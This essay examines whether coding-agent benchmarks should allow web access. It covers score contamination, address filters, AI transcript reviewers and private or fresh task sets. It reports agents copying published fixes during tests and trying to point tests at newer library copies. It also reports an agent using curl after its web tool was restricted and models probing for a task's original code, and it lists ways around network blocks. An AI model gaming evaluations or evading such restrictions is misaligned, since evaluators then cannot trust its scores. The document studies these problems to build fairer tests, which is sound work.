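A developer with web access should choose B. Agent A scores higher on the closed test because that test doesn't use the skill that makes B better. The open test ranks the two correctly because *r* inflates both scores equally. An evaluator who only wants to choose between agents can tolerate a large *r* as long as it is the same for each.

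That condition is the argument's weak point. If A retrieved fixes for 20% of tasks instead of 8%, its open score would rise to 92%, and the open test would also rank the wrong agent first. Closed scores are misleading when agents differ a lot in *h*, and open scores when they differ a lot in *r*.

Agents seem to vary in how well they use documentation. dbt Labs, which makes software for transforming data, found that when users asked how to configure its product, agents sometimes fetched the documentation and sometimes relied on what they remembered from training. Yang reports that in 2,400 runs on 20 documentation sites, Claude Code and Codex guessed addresses that didn't exist and read irrelevant pages before they found the right one. Giving them an index file cut the error rate by almost 90%. Both companies have an interest in better documentation tools, and neither result compares coding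 agents on bug fixes. The results make it plausible that *h* differs between agents, but they don't show that it differs enough to reverse a ranking.

The evidence for differences in *r* is stronger but also indirect. It is the wide gap between models' violation rates in the audit by Luo and colleagues. Those rates are not values of *r*, partly because a model may copy a fix it could have written. Still, nobody has documented a gap in honest web use that is nearly as wide. For tests built from published fixes, the ranking argument therefore shows what a closed test could get wrong, but not that an open one would do better.

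### Measuring the ceiling

Safety evaluators who want to know the most a system can do have another reason to allow web access, as CAISI concedes for some tests. An estimate that is too high may lead to unnecessary safeguards, while one that is too low may lead a developer to release a dangerous system without enough of them. A closed-book score leaves out *h* by design, so it is too low unless the model remembers answers it would have found on the web.

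For some risks, the estimate should also include *r*. A criminal breaking into a company gains as much from an attack program that the agent downloads as from one that it writes. If the danger is that an agent will make published attacks usable by people who couldn't use them before, the benchmark should measure how well the agent finds and adapts those attacks.

CAISI's rules for CVE-Bench, a test in which agents exploit a known vulnerability, show how hard it is to decide what to permit. The original rule forbade agents from looking up more details of the vulnerability. CAISI found this too broad, because human researchers often download a program's source code to study it. The new rule allows that but still forbids agents from looking up detailed analyses or exploit code. This is a sensible way to test whether an agent can develop an exploit, but it doesn't measure the most an agent could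 achieve, because a real attacker would look for published exploit code first. To measure that, an evaluator would have to drop the prohibition and count retrieving an answer as success.

Web access doesn't guarantee that a score shows the most a model can do. Claude Opus 4.6 had web access in all nine harnesses on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, and its scores still differed by some 20 points. Anyone who had tested it only in the weakest harness would have underestimated it badly. Wanting to measure a model's best performance is a reason to give it good tools of every kind, not only web access.

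### Porting a patch and fixing a new bug

Many people who dislike closed tests argue that looking things up is good engineering. On Hacker News, one commenter asked whether we want to evaluate models "as pupils at school" or "as coworkers", and said that coworkers should get the full internet. Others replied that benchmarks should run offline. Another commenter thought both sides were missing the point, because users need agents that respect the limits they set, whether or not searching is acceptable in general.

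The coworker comparison fits some jobs. Suppose a company runs version 2 of a web library and can't upgrade soon. The library's developers publish a security fix only for version 4, and the company asks an agent to protect version 2. A good engineer would start with the published fix, because the developers know the code and may have blocked variants of the attack that the public notice doesn't mention. A fix written from scratch could stop only the reported attack.

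The agent should find the security notice and the commit that fixed the flaw, check whether version 2 has the same flaw, and port the fix to version 2. Porting takes skill because the vulnerable function may be in a different file in version 2, or the fix may call a helper function that version 2 lacks. The agent has to adapt the change and its tests, then make sure that the rest of version 2 still works. A closed network would force the agent to invent its own fix instead of using the published one, which is a bad way to do the job.

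Someone who favours closed tests can accept all of this and still deny that an open-web SWE-bench score measures skill at porting fixes. The reference fix in a SWE-bench task fits the repository unchanged, so an agent that copies it shows that it can find a patch, but not that it can tell whether a patch applies to another version or adapt one that doesn't fit. A proper test of porting would give the agent the published fix and grade its work on the older version, which could be done offline.

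Suppose the company's own billing program accepts invoice numbers that end in a line break. The cause is the same as in django-11099, a pattern that ends in `$` instead of `\Z`, but the program is private and nobody has published a fix. One agent solved the Django task by downloading a newer release and copying the changed line. That success gives the company no reason to expect that the agent can fix the invoice bug. A second agent solved the Django task by reading Python's documentation, which explains how `$` treats a final line break. That agent can read the same page again and apply the rule to invoices.

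Both agents submitted the same patch, so an open-book benchmark without further checks gives them the same score. If the user's job was to repair Django, both lookups were good engineering, but only the second agent's would help with the invoices. A closed-book test rules out both. That is a small handicap for the second agent here, because most models have learned Python's pattern rules or can discover them with a quick experiment. The handicap would be much larger if the bug involved an outside service whose rules had changed after the model's training, because neither the model's memory nor the code in the sandbox would contain the answer.

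## The case for allowing the web but blocking the answer

Filtered access aims to block only the routes to the known fix, leaving documentation and general search open. For example, an agent could read Python's documentation but not download the repaired version of Django. A perfect filter would remove *r*, what only the published fix adds to the score, and keep *h*, what honest web use adds. The score would then be *d + h*, which is what matters for new bugs.

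Cursor and CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* both argue that the right level of access depends on the test. Jain, at Cursor, thinks evaluators should first decide what behaviour they want to measure, and accepts that broad access may belong in a test of how well agents use the context around a codebase. But neither organisation favours letting agents look up public bug fixes. Cursor lets agents reach only package registries, the public indexes that tools like `pip` download from, and CAISI runs its coding tests offline. Evaluators whose tasks need outside information allow more access.

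### Blocking addresses

*BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 500 tasks, 200 of which involve code or discussions from another project. In one of these, a weather-data library has to send requests to a separate server program, and the agent needs to know how that program handles them. Blocking all of GitHub would remove much of the material such tasks are about.

The web-enabled agent SearchSWE has a blocklist for the repository under repair. The list covers the repository's GitHub and GitLab pages, the addresses that serve its raw files, and attempts to download it with Git. It applies to both search results and shell commands, because an agent that can't open a page through one can try the other. Documentation and related projects stay open, and most models scored somewhat higher with this access than without it. But the filter recognises the repository by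 its address, so a copy under another name or on an unlisted site could get through.

The Center for AI Safety blocks five GitHub domains. This also prevents the agent from reaching copies of the project elsewhere on GitHub, but it blocks every other project's code and documentation there too. The loss could be large, because GitHub was the site that Factory's agent fetched most often in ordinary work. The Center warns that its fixes may not be comprehensive.

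*VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can upgrade software packages that have known security flaws. It blocks GitHub and three services that serve copies of its files, and applies matching rules to Claude Code's page-fetching tool. The block interfered with ordinary work. The build tool Gradle normally downloads parts of itself from GitHub, so the evaluators had to install those parts in advance. They also exempted two repositories from the network block because their set-up needs GitHub. An agent can read a changelog on a project's own website but not on GitHub, even if the text is the same.

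Pasiunaite and colleagues list several ways around their block. The block changes the file the sandbox uses to look up site names, so an agent can bypass it by looking names up elsewhere or by using a numeric address. A stricter firewall would stop both. Unlisted mirrors, web archives and the text shown in search results are harder to block. Anyone can copy a public repository, and the evaluator has to find every copy because an agent needs only one. The mirror that one of Cursor's agents found was a copy of the benchmark itself, which is easy to leave off a list of code hosts.

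Blocklists work better when few copies of the solution exist. Rajendhran, in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, describes a benchmark that the company Superconductor made from its own codebase. In 49 of 339 runs, agents had retrieved the developers' solution. The company removed the later project history, blocked GitHub and left other network access unchanged. In the rerun, the agents' logs contained no reference to the merged change or to any later commit. This is encouraging, but a company's own application is unlikely to have public mirrors or published releases, whereas Django has many of both.

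### Allowlists and the package-registry leak

An allowlist blocks every address except the ones on it. An evaluator can then block a mirror without knowing about it, but has to predict which sources an honest agent will need. CAISI based its policy for cybersecurity tests on what agents had used, and it plans to keep monitoring what agents try to reach. That seems wise, because a list drawn from past runs suits the agents in those runs, and a new agent could score lower for preferring a good source that nobody listed.

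Cursor sends the sandbox's traffic through a proxy that allows connections only to listed package registries. An agent can install dependencies but can't search the web or read forums, so the test is close to closed-book. The control, which Jain calls "best-effort", still leaves a way for an agent to find the answer.

As the Django example showed, a registry also carries releases newer than the fix. Python packages usually contain readable source code, so an agent that installs a newer release can read the repaired file without another network request. A filter that checks only addresses can't prevent this, because the download comes from the same site as any other package.

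CAISI found this leak in its own tests. It had left internet access on during SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install dependencies, and OpenAI's o3 used it to read newer versions of the libraries it was repairing, either on GitHub or by installing the latest release. CAISI confirmed two successful cases in 498 tasks. In other runs, o3 tried unsuccessfully to make the tests use a newer installed copy instead of the code it was supposed to fix. These few cases show that the leak is possible, but they come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how often current agents do this.

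An evaluator could have the proxy block the project's own package, but other distributors often repackage the same code, as Debian does with Django. Offering only releases older than the fix would be more thorough. Neither method suits VulnBump, where the task is to install newer releases. About 25 of its 43 repositories are published libraries, so a later release may show how the developers made the same upgrade. In most bug-fixing tests, the evaluator can avoid the problem by installing the dependencies beforehand and blocking access to the registry, as Epoch AI does.

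### Rules and what happens to runs that break them

A written rule can make distinctions that an address filter can't, such as allowing an agent to install packages but forbidding it to read a newer release of the project it is repairing.

When CAISI reviewed its logs, it found that its own rules had caused some of the confusion. In Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string, CAISI had never told agents not to look up the string or a walkthrough. In CVE-Bench, the old rule was so broad that it forbade honest research. CAISI now puts rules in clearly labelled blocks and keeps hints out of them. It advises evaluators to state every rule they intend to enforce and no others, because otherwise they may penalise agents for breaking a rule they weren't told about or put agents that obey an unenforced rule at a disadvantage.

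An instruction alone may reduce lookups, but evaluators still need a policy for runs that break it. CAISI suggests finding and discarding such runs when they are rare. When they are common, it suggests adding an AI judge to the scoring so that a violation automatically counts as a failure.

Failing a contaminated run, as Terminal-Bench does, can understate what the agent could do honestly. Discarding the run removes the task from the agent's average, which inflates the score of an agent that cheats mainly on the tasks it finds hardest. Superconductor excluded the contaminated runs and ran the agents again with the routes to the answers closed, and its top-ranked agent fell to eighth. Rerunning takes more compute but is the fairest of these options, because an agent that cheated is still scored on what it can do honestly.

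### Reviewing trajectories

Evaluators produce too many trajectories for people to read, so AI models do most of the checking. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which several models review the same run. Each model receives the trajectory, the result, the reference fix and a list of forbidden behaviours, with examples of what does and doesn't count. The model rates its confidence in each suspected violation from 1 to 10 and cites the supporting messages. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, after people had checked every successful one.

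CAISI deliberately started with "overzealous" reviewers, reasoning that people can dismiss a false alarm but will never see an unflagged violation. The reviewers often mistook unusual but honest solutions for cheating, especially in the hacking puzzles. They improved when CAISI gave them the intended solution. Clearer rules in the agents' instructions also reduced false positives, although CAISI gives no figures.

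Comparing the agent's patch with the reference fix takes less work but can't establish how the agent produced the patch. SWE-bench (2025) describes a script that strips out comments and other incidental differences, then looks for exact matches. A set of submitted patches was treated as suspicious only if a high percentage matched. That caution makes sense because a single match on a fix as short as Django's is weak evidence of copying.

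An evaluator who allows the web but blocks the answer needs to keep records of each run to check that the block held. Pasiunaite and colleagues did not keep Claude Code's transcripts, so they can't tell whether any agent got around their block.

### Who decides what is too close

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on which web use to allow. In this benchmark, an agent receives a working program and its documentation, and must write new source code that behaves the same way. The researchers first tried leaving the web open, forbidding agents to look up the program's source code, and checking for violations afterwards. Nine AI judges from three model families reviewed each run, and five votes were enough to flag it.

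The judges disagreed on 40–57% of tasks for the three stronger models. Some dissent is expected among nine judges, but overall agreement was also only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.57 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read source code already stored in the sandbox for other libraries that the program might use, and five of the nine judges called this a violation. In another, the same model read the public documentation for the project's own code library. Four judges called that a violation, so the run still counted.

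The rules may have caused some of the disagreement. The judges' list of violations included reading the stored source code of dependencies. The instructions that Yang and colleagues published for agents, which come from the later offline version, forbid obtaining "this project's source code" and don't mention unrelated libraries. If the earlier instructions had the same gap, the first agent broke a rule that wasn't in its instructions. Better drafting could fix that, but some cases are harder to settle. While rebuilding the video tool FFmpeg, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the question of whether it could download a permitted dependency that was in FFmpeg's own repository. In such a case, an agent must either forgo legitimate help or risk disqualification.

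Yang and colleagues described filtering as a cat-and-mouse game and cut off network access. Their experience is the best argument against filtering, but it probably overstates the difficulty for bug fixes, because a SWE-bench judge can compare what the agent read with one particular change, while in ProgramBench the forbidden material is a program's whole source code.

Other evaluators let the judge answer "uncertain" when a case is ambiguous. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes one such check of ProgramBench runs, in which pattern matching picks out suspicious commands and files, and Claude Sonnet 5 then gives a verdict. Evaluators still have to decide how to score an uncertain run.

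Human experts can settle some cases, and they sometimes disagree with the AI reviewers. The engineers who repaired *SWE-Bench Pro V2* rejected 26 AI-raised flags claiming that a task's instructions gave away the solution, the kind of flag that most often proved wrong. Those flags concerned instructions rather than web pages, but the judgement is similar, since the reviewer must decide when helpful information becomes the answer. How the agent used the information may also matter. In 32 of Superconductor's 49 contaminated runs, the agent reused the developers' solution directly, and in the other 17 it read the solution and relied on it without copying. Rajendhran counted both groups as contaminated, which seems right, because paraphrasing a known solution doesn't show that the agent could have found it on its own.

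### Sorting the sources for one bug

One *BeyondSWE* task concerns trame-server, a Python library that runs a web server. The library ignored the network address users set through an argument or environment variable and listened on `localhost`, which only programs on the same machine can reach. The task is linked to PyVista, a plotting library that uses trame-server.

Suppose that an agent working on this bug can find five sources. An evaluator might begin by sorting them as follows.

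| Source | First ruling | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| trame-server's manual | Allowed | The current edition may describe behaviour that the fix introduced |
| Forum thread about the symptom | Allowed | Someone may have posted the corrected lines |
| PyVista's code | Allowed | It may contain a workaround that resembles the fix |
| Newer release of trame-server | Forbidden | The agent may install it by accident |
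| Merged fix | Forbidden | Nothing |

Even the software's manual can contain part of the answer, because developers update manuals along with the software. For example, the current edition might explain which of two settings takes priority when a user supplies both. That explanation reveals part of the answer if the developers settled the question only when they fixed the bug and the hidden tests check it.

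The task was designed around outside material like PyVista's code, but if PyVista's developers had worked around the bug by setting the address themselves, an agent could adapt most of the fix from their code. Conversely, an agent that installs PyVista to reproduce the bug might also get a newer trame-server release that contains the fix, even if it wasn't looking for one. A reasonable rule would penalise the agent for reading the repaired file, not for having it on disk, but applying that rule requires checking the trajectory.

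In a forum thread, the line between helpful context and the answer is arbitrary because successive posts can bring the agent gradually closer to the fix. One user might describe the symptom, which the agent already knows. Another might add that the server never reads the setting, a third might name the faulty function, and a fourth might explain in plain English what to change. For a one-line bug, that explanation is as useful as the code. A filter that allows the thread but blocks the merged fix can therefore let the whole answer through, while one that blocks every page discussing the cause removes much of what makes web search useful.

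A cut-off date would be less arbitrary. The evaluator could allow anything that was public before the developers published their fix, since a person working on the bug at the time could have used it. This fits CAISI's idea of contamination as information that wouldn't be available in the realistic setting. The rule would permit the old manual, the old PyVista code and even a forum post that had already solved the problem. But it would also exclude later tutorials unrelated to the bug, and the evaluator would need archived copies to enforce it, because most live web pages show only their current version.

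On the live web, an evaluator can publish its rules for what counts as looking up the answer before the test, then report two scores, one that counts disputed runs as passes and one that counts them as failures. If the agents rank in the same order on both scores, exactly where the evaluator draws the line between allowed help and the answer doesn't affect the ranking.

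## The case for using tasks that have no public answer

Evaluators need filters, rules and judges only because the reference fix is on the web. Some evaluators blame the tasks. They think it was a mistake to build tests from bugs that people had already fixed in public, and that cutting off the web penalizes agents that wouldn't have copied the fix. Jain restricts the network only for tests built from old public repositories. The need for this restriction is one reason Cursor prefers tests like CursorBench, its internal benchmark, in which agents can use their tools as they would at work.

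When a task has no published fix, *r* is zero and the open-book score is *d + h*, the figure that matters for new bugs. Nobody has to decide which web pages come too close to the answer. Running the same tasks offline gives *d*, and subtracting it from the open-book score gives *h*, the value of honest web use.

The case for these tasks depends on their answers not being public. Evaluators have tried private code, newly written tasks and recently filed issues. These differ in where the fix is and how long the task goes without a public answer.

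| Benchmark | Tasks | Where the fix is | What ends a task's clean period |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | Undisclosed | Mostly Cursor's own code and other controlled sources | The code enters training data |
| SWE-Bench Pro, commercial part | 276 | Startups' private code | The code leaks |
| DeepSWE | 113 | Written for the benchmark | Someone posts a solution |
| SWE-rebench | 57 in February 2026 | The project's public repository | A newer model comes out |
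| SWE-bench-Live | 1,319 at launch | The project's public repository | A newer model comes out |

For the last two, the clean period concerns training only. An agent with open web access can reach the fix from the first day.

### Private code

Cursor makes its tasks from its engineers' ordinary work. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain describes a tool that traces a finished change back to the request a developer gave the agent. The request becomes the task, and the finished change becomes the reference solution. Real requests are often short and vague. One task described in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* consists of an error trace and the word "fix". Because such a request has many acceptable answers, Cursor uses AI graders. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Cursor's leaderboard for version 4.0 with 57.8%, so the benchmark can still separate strong models. Private tasks let agents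 use the web without finding a published answer, but the leaderboard doesn't show whether the agents had web access.

The commercial part of SWE-Bench Pro comes from 18 private repositories. Deng and colleagues bought some of the code from startups and got the rest through companies that Scale AI had acquired or its employees had founded. They looked for pairs of consecutive commits in which the second fixed a bug or added a feature, then had people write the requirements. Scale AI publishes scores on these tasks but can't legally release the code.

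SWE-Bench Pro also has 858 held-out tasks, which are secret in a weaker sense. Scale AI keeps the list of tasks private, but the code comes from public repositories. Keeping the list private stops a developer from training on it, but an agent with web access could still read its task, recognise the project and find the fix. Deng and colleagues chose projects whose licences might deter companies from using the code in commercial training, but these licences don't stop an agent from looking up the fix online.

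Even with truly private code, the evaluator has to remove later commits from the sandbox, as Superconductor learned from the benchmark it made from its own codebase.

Secrecy can also fail by accident. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that a snapshot of its codebase had slipped into the training data of a model it built with SpaceXAI. Cursor couldn't say how much this helped the model on CursorBench, so it left the score out and removed the data for future models. The accident is understandable, since the training used trillions of tokens of Cursor data and the benchmark draws on Cursor's own sessions. Without the disclosure, outsiders would have had little chance of noticing it.

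### Tasks written for the test

Huang and colleagues released DeepSWE in July 2026. Its 113 tasks use real open-source projects from 91 repositories, but the changes an agent must make are invented. *MemTrace* (2026) lists 35 tasks in TypeScript, 34 each in Python and Go, and five each in JavaScript and Rust. The benchmark's makers wrote new reference solutions and, according to *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), kept them out of the projects. An agent can therefore download a project's newest release without finding the change it has to make. The makers also wrote tests by hand to check how the program behaves and ran every model in one harness that offers only a command line, as *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) explains.

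The NVIDIA audit by Ludwig and colleagues shows how much difference this makes. They gave three open-weight models network access and no instruction about looking up answers. On SWE-bench Multilingual, between 36% and 72% of runs passed with the help of a shortcut, such as downloading the fix. On DeepSWE, between 3% and 8% did. The models still tried to take shortcuts there, with AI judges finding at least one attempt in 55% to 89% of runs, but there was much less for them to find.

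The remaining few percent may not come from the web. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had the same rate, 7.7%, with the network on and off. Some of the remainder may also be misjudgement. When people checked a sample of verdicts on SWE-bench Multilingual, they agreed with the judges about successful shortcuts 82% of the time. That is enough agreement to establish a gap of 30 points or more, but not to interpret a rate of 3%. DeepSWE is therefore much better than SWE-bench for comparing scores with and without the network.

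Solutions to DeepSWE tasks will probably become public. The maintainers of one of the 91 projects might add a feature that a task asks for, or somebody might post a solved task. Ludwig and colleagues also plan to publish the full trajectories of their runs. Outsiders need those records to check the audit, but the successful trajectories contain working solutions. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* tries to delay the problem by using 100 tasks written by experts and keeping 76 of them private. It also compared the tasks with 93 public benchmark datasets to catch accidental copies.

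A task written for a benchmark also reflects what its author thought to ask for. *RealSWE* (2026), a benchmark of realistic user requests, considered drawing on DeepSWE but found that only 19 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks met its selection criterion, and all 19 were requests for new features. The criterion served RealSWE's own purposes, so this is thin evidence that the other 94 tasks are unrealistic. The absence of bug fixes among the 19 does point to a gap, because much of a maintainer's work is fixing bugs. A convincing bug is harder to invent than a feature, since the writer knows the cause in advance and an agent may suspect that the bug was planted. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) quotes Claude Opus 4.8 deciding, rightly or wrongly, that someone had introduced a bug on purpose. The model then set out to find what had changed since the previous commit.

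### Recently filed issues

SWE-rebench, from the cloud company Nebius, and SWE-bench-Live, from Microsoft, automate SWE-bench's method of building tasks so that new tasks can replace old ones. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) started with about 450,000 pull requests. They filtered and tested these much as SWE-bench's makers had, but used a language model to work out how to install each project. This left 21,336 Python tasks, meant mainly for training agents, and a separate selection of 294 for evaluation. The leaderboard has since moved to monthly batches. The February batch had 57 problems from 46 repositories (SWE-rebench, 2026), and Nebius' *SWE-rebench leaderboard* dataset now contains 860 tasks from past rounds.

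*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, along with a plan to add more each month. All the tasks are based on issues filed between January 2024 and April 2025, and an AI agent builds the sandbox for each one.

Fresh tasks avoid training contamination, because a model can't have learned a fix that developers wrote after its release. Badertdinov and colleagues found that one DeepSeek model scored 39.7% on SWE-bench Verified but 21.3% on tasks from March and April 2025. Memorization is only one possible reason for the gap. People had screened the Verified tasks, while the new ones had passed only automatic checks, and the researchers warn that some of the new tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone.

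Those checks were weak. The model's judgments of whether an issue was clear agreed with human labels 79% of the time, no better than always choosing the more common label. Its judgments of whether the tests were fair agreed 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common label. SWE-rebench has since added a manual check of each month's tasks.

A fresh task also ages quickly. SWE-rebench marks a result as possibly contaminated if the task is older than the model. The tested version of GPT-5.4 is dated 5 March 2026, so the whole February batch predates it. The actual risk of contamination in that case is small, since training data usually ends well before release, but it grows with every later model. Another drawback of replacing tasks so often is that the batches are small. In the February round, the first and seventh systems were three percentage points apart, which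 is less than two tasks.

None of this addresses runtime contamination. The tests for each task come from the pull request that fixed the bug, so the fix is public before any agent sees the task. In the conference talk *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov (2026) described how Claude Code looked up fixes when his team ran it on bugs that were new to the model. The agent first found the fix in the repository's history. After the team removed the later commits, the agent used its web tool to read the original issue and pull-request discussion on GitHub. When the team restricted that tool, the agent fetched the discussion with `curl` and read the project's updated tests.

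SWE-rebench now switches off the built-in web search in Claude Code and Codex. A third agent, Junie, had no such switch, so the team checked by hand that its runs had not relied on web search "beyond the task's original GitHub repository". This exception is strange because the original repository contains the fix.

Senior SWE-Bench, a set of 100 tasks from the data company Snorkel AI, shows how open internet access can seem safe at first. The tasks are based on real projects, and Snorkel allowed internet access so that agents could set up their own environments. Initially, fewer than 1% of runs showed signs of cheating. Snorkel then tested Claude Fable 5, which showed signs of knowing it was being benchmarked in 49% of runs, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 4.8. In one run, it recognised a task as a change from the photo-storage project Immich and checked whether it could reach the original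 code. Snorkel then limited access to an allowlist and dropped from the main leaderboard the 12 tasks on which any agent had cheated successfully. Dropping whole tasks is fairer than discarding individual runs because all the agents are still compared on the same tasks. Snorkel's Ehrenberg now recommends little or no internet access by default, especially for tasks taken from real projects.

An evaluator could avoid published fixes by choosing issues that are still open. But open issues have no reference fix to check the tests against, so someone has to write both the fix and the tests, which is most of the work of writing a task from scratch. The maintainers may also publish their own fix during the evaluation.

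SWE-bench-Live routes package downloads through an index that offers only releases older than the task's starting commit, so that newer packages don't break old projects. An evaluator could keep that index in place while the agent works to guard against the package-registry leak.

### What outsiders cannot check

Keeping tasks private hides their faults as well as their answers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* could examine all 731 public tasks, and kept 642 after several rounds of repair. Scale AI made the commercial tasks by the same general method, but nobody outside the company can check them for similar faults. When the original benchmark came out, the best scores were 23.3% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the commercial ones. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the complexity of company code. But faulty tasks would also lower the commercial score, and memorised public fixes would raise the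 public one, so the two scores don't show what caused the gap.

Another problem with CursorBench is that Cursor sells some of the models it ranks, a conflict of interest that Digital Applied (2026) also points out. The ranking doesn't look like self-promotion, since Cursor's Composer 2.5 came 73rd of 81 entries on version 4.0 and Grok 4.7, which Cursor helped to train, came no higher than 20th. But a benchmark built from one company's sessions can unintentionally favour models trained on similar sessions. Epoch AI also lists CursorBench results, but it copies them from Cursor's leaderboard, so they are not an independent measurement.

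Replacing private tasks makes progress even harder to follow. Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% on version 4.0 at its extra-high setting, while Cursor reports 48.6% at the same setting on version 4.1. Readers can't tell how much of that difference comes from easier questions without seeing the tasks. Publishing a sample, as *ExpertCrowd-SWE* does with 24 of its tasks, at least lets outsiders judge what kind of work the hidden tasks involve.

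### The work of keeping a set clean

These benchmarks all need regular replacement or repair, and published figures suggest that this takes a lot of labour. According to Zhang and colleagues, 68 expert annotators needed about a year to assemble the 1,632 tasks of Multi-SWE-bench, or 24 per annotator. At that rate, replacing a set the size of DeepSWE once a year would take about five annotators. This estimate could be too high, because the annotators may not have worked full time, or too low, because they were preparing bugs that already had fixes and tests, whereas DeepSWE's writers had to create both.

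Checking existing tasks takes less work than writing new ones. For V2, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the problems that AI auditors had flagged, or about 33 minutes for each of the original tasks. But tasks can need more checking after release. Snorkel AI lists Terminal-Bench 3.0 as a July 2026 release with 74 tasks. By August, version 4.0 had removed eight of them and revised another 20, so more than a third had changed within about a month.

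Automation moves much of the work from people to machines. Zhang and colleagues hope to maintain SWE-bench-Live with almost no manual effort, and their software automates a step that took more than 200 hours for SWE-Gym, an earlier collection. SWE-rebench's experience suggests that some human work will remain, because defects in tasks often appear only when agents attempt them. Its team therefore prepares 10% more tasks than it needs. It also runs every system five times on each task, which meant almost 9,700 attempts for the 34 systems ranked in February. Each task needs a sandbox image of one to ten gigabytes.

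SchrodingerRepo disguises old repositories, which takes less labour than writing new tasks, but an agent that recognises the original repository can still find the fix online. Tasks built from recently filed issues are the easiest to produce automatically, but they still need a restricted network. An evaluator who wants to leave the web open needs tasks that people write by hand or that a company keeps private.

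## How much of an open-web score comes from copying the known fix

Evaluators can measure copying by reading the trajectories and counting the runs in which the agent obtained the reference fix, or by comparing the agent's scores with the routes to the fix open and blocked. The two methods can give very different numbers for the same agent. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs, but its score fell by only 14 percentage points when Cursor blocked the routes.

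### How often agents retrieve the fix

The first counts were very low. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that lookup produced a successful solution in 0.1% of CAISI's SWE-bench Verified logs. The logs cover five models that each attempted 498 tasks once, and the successes are the two o3 runs described earlier. For o3 alone, the rate was 0.4%. The count is a lower bound because CAISI's AI reviewers may have missed some cases. In the same logs, CAISI saw Opus 4 open later commits in the project history, but never the one containing the fix it needed.

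*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), which tests whether instruction files in a repository help coding agents, also let the agents use the web on SWE-bench tasks. A manual check found no copying, and web access made up less than 1% of tool calls.

Some later counts are far higher. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared harnesses on SWE-bench Verified and at first left the network on. They then searched the agents' commands for signs of fetching the fix, such as a request for a commit's patch or for the repaired file. DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched it in 312 of 439 runs, or 71%. In 152 of those runs the agent cited the number of the task's issue or pull request, and in all but two it went on to edit a file. Claude models fetched the fix in 4 of 445 runs.

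Among the DeepSeek and Qwen runs, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. This 25-point difference is a poor estimate of how much copying raised the pass rate, because the agents chose when to search. If they searched mainly on tasks they found hard, copying added more than 25 points on those tasks, but it added less if the stronger models did most of the fetching.

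Cursor's audit covered 731 trajectories of Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting, the same as the number of public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An AI auditor read the problem statement and the trajectory without seeing whether the run had passed. Jain reports that in 57% of trajectories, the agent found the merged pull request or the repaired file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project history. The better-known figure of 63% is for successful runs only. Jain doesn't report how often people agreed with the auditor, though near-verbatim copying is relatively easy to judge.

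Looking up the fix may be unusually easy on SWE-Bench Pro. According to *Ouroboros*, its task identifiers reveal the commit that fixed the bug, so an agent that sees the identifier can request that commit directly. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found a frontier model copying from GitHub on 351 of the original tasks, or 48% of the benchmark.

But newer models don't always copy more. When the same team left the network open on the repaired tasks, Opus 5 contacted a code host in 32 of 642 runs, or 5%, and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. The repaired instructions may have given it less reason to look. Luo and colleagues also found far fewer violations by Fable 5.1 than by its predecessor. Copying rates depend on the model, prompt and set of tasks, so Cursor's 63% can't be applied to coding agents in general.

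Copying can also be measured by checking patches instead of trajectories. SWE-bench ran its matching script on past leaderboard submissions and found that, on average, 6.7% of a submission's patches for SWE-bench Verified contained the exact reference fix. No submission exceeded 13%, except one whose file had apparently included reference fixes by mistake. The true copying rate could be higher, because the script misses a copied fix if the agent renames one variable.

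### How far scores fall when the fix is out of reach

Jain's team reran the agents in Cursor's strict harness. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. For SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor published scores for 18 combinations of model and effort setting.

| System | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop (points) |
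|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the standard score rose by 14.8 points but the strict score rose by only 6.0, so about 60% of the apparent improvement disappeared once the routes were closed. The loss also varied with effort, though unevenly. Opus 4.8 lost 5.2 points at its lowest effort setting, 3.8 at high and 9.1 at maximum.

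Jain concludes that this behaviour is far more common with newer, more sophisticated models. The Opus results fit that conclusion, but the GPT results don't, because the drops for GPT models were generally smaller and GPT-5.5 lost slightly less than GPT-5.4.

Results from the Center for AI Safety are in line with the small drops. With GitHub blocked and the history hidden, the center measured 56.7% for Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, above the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in Codex, three points below OpenAI's figure. These comparisons are only weak support, because the set-ups differed and the developers may have blocked some of the same routes to the known fix.

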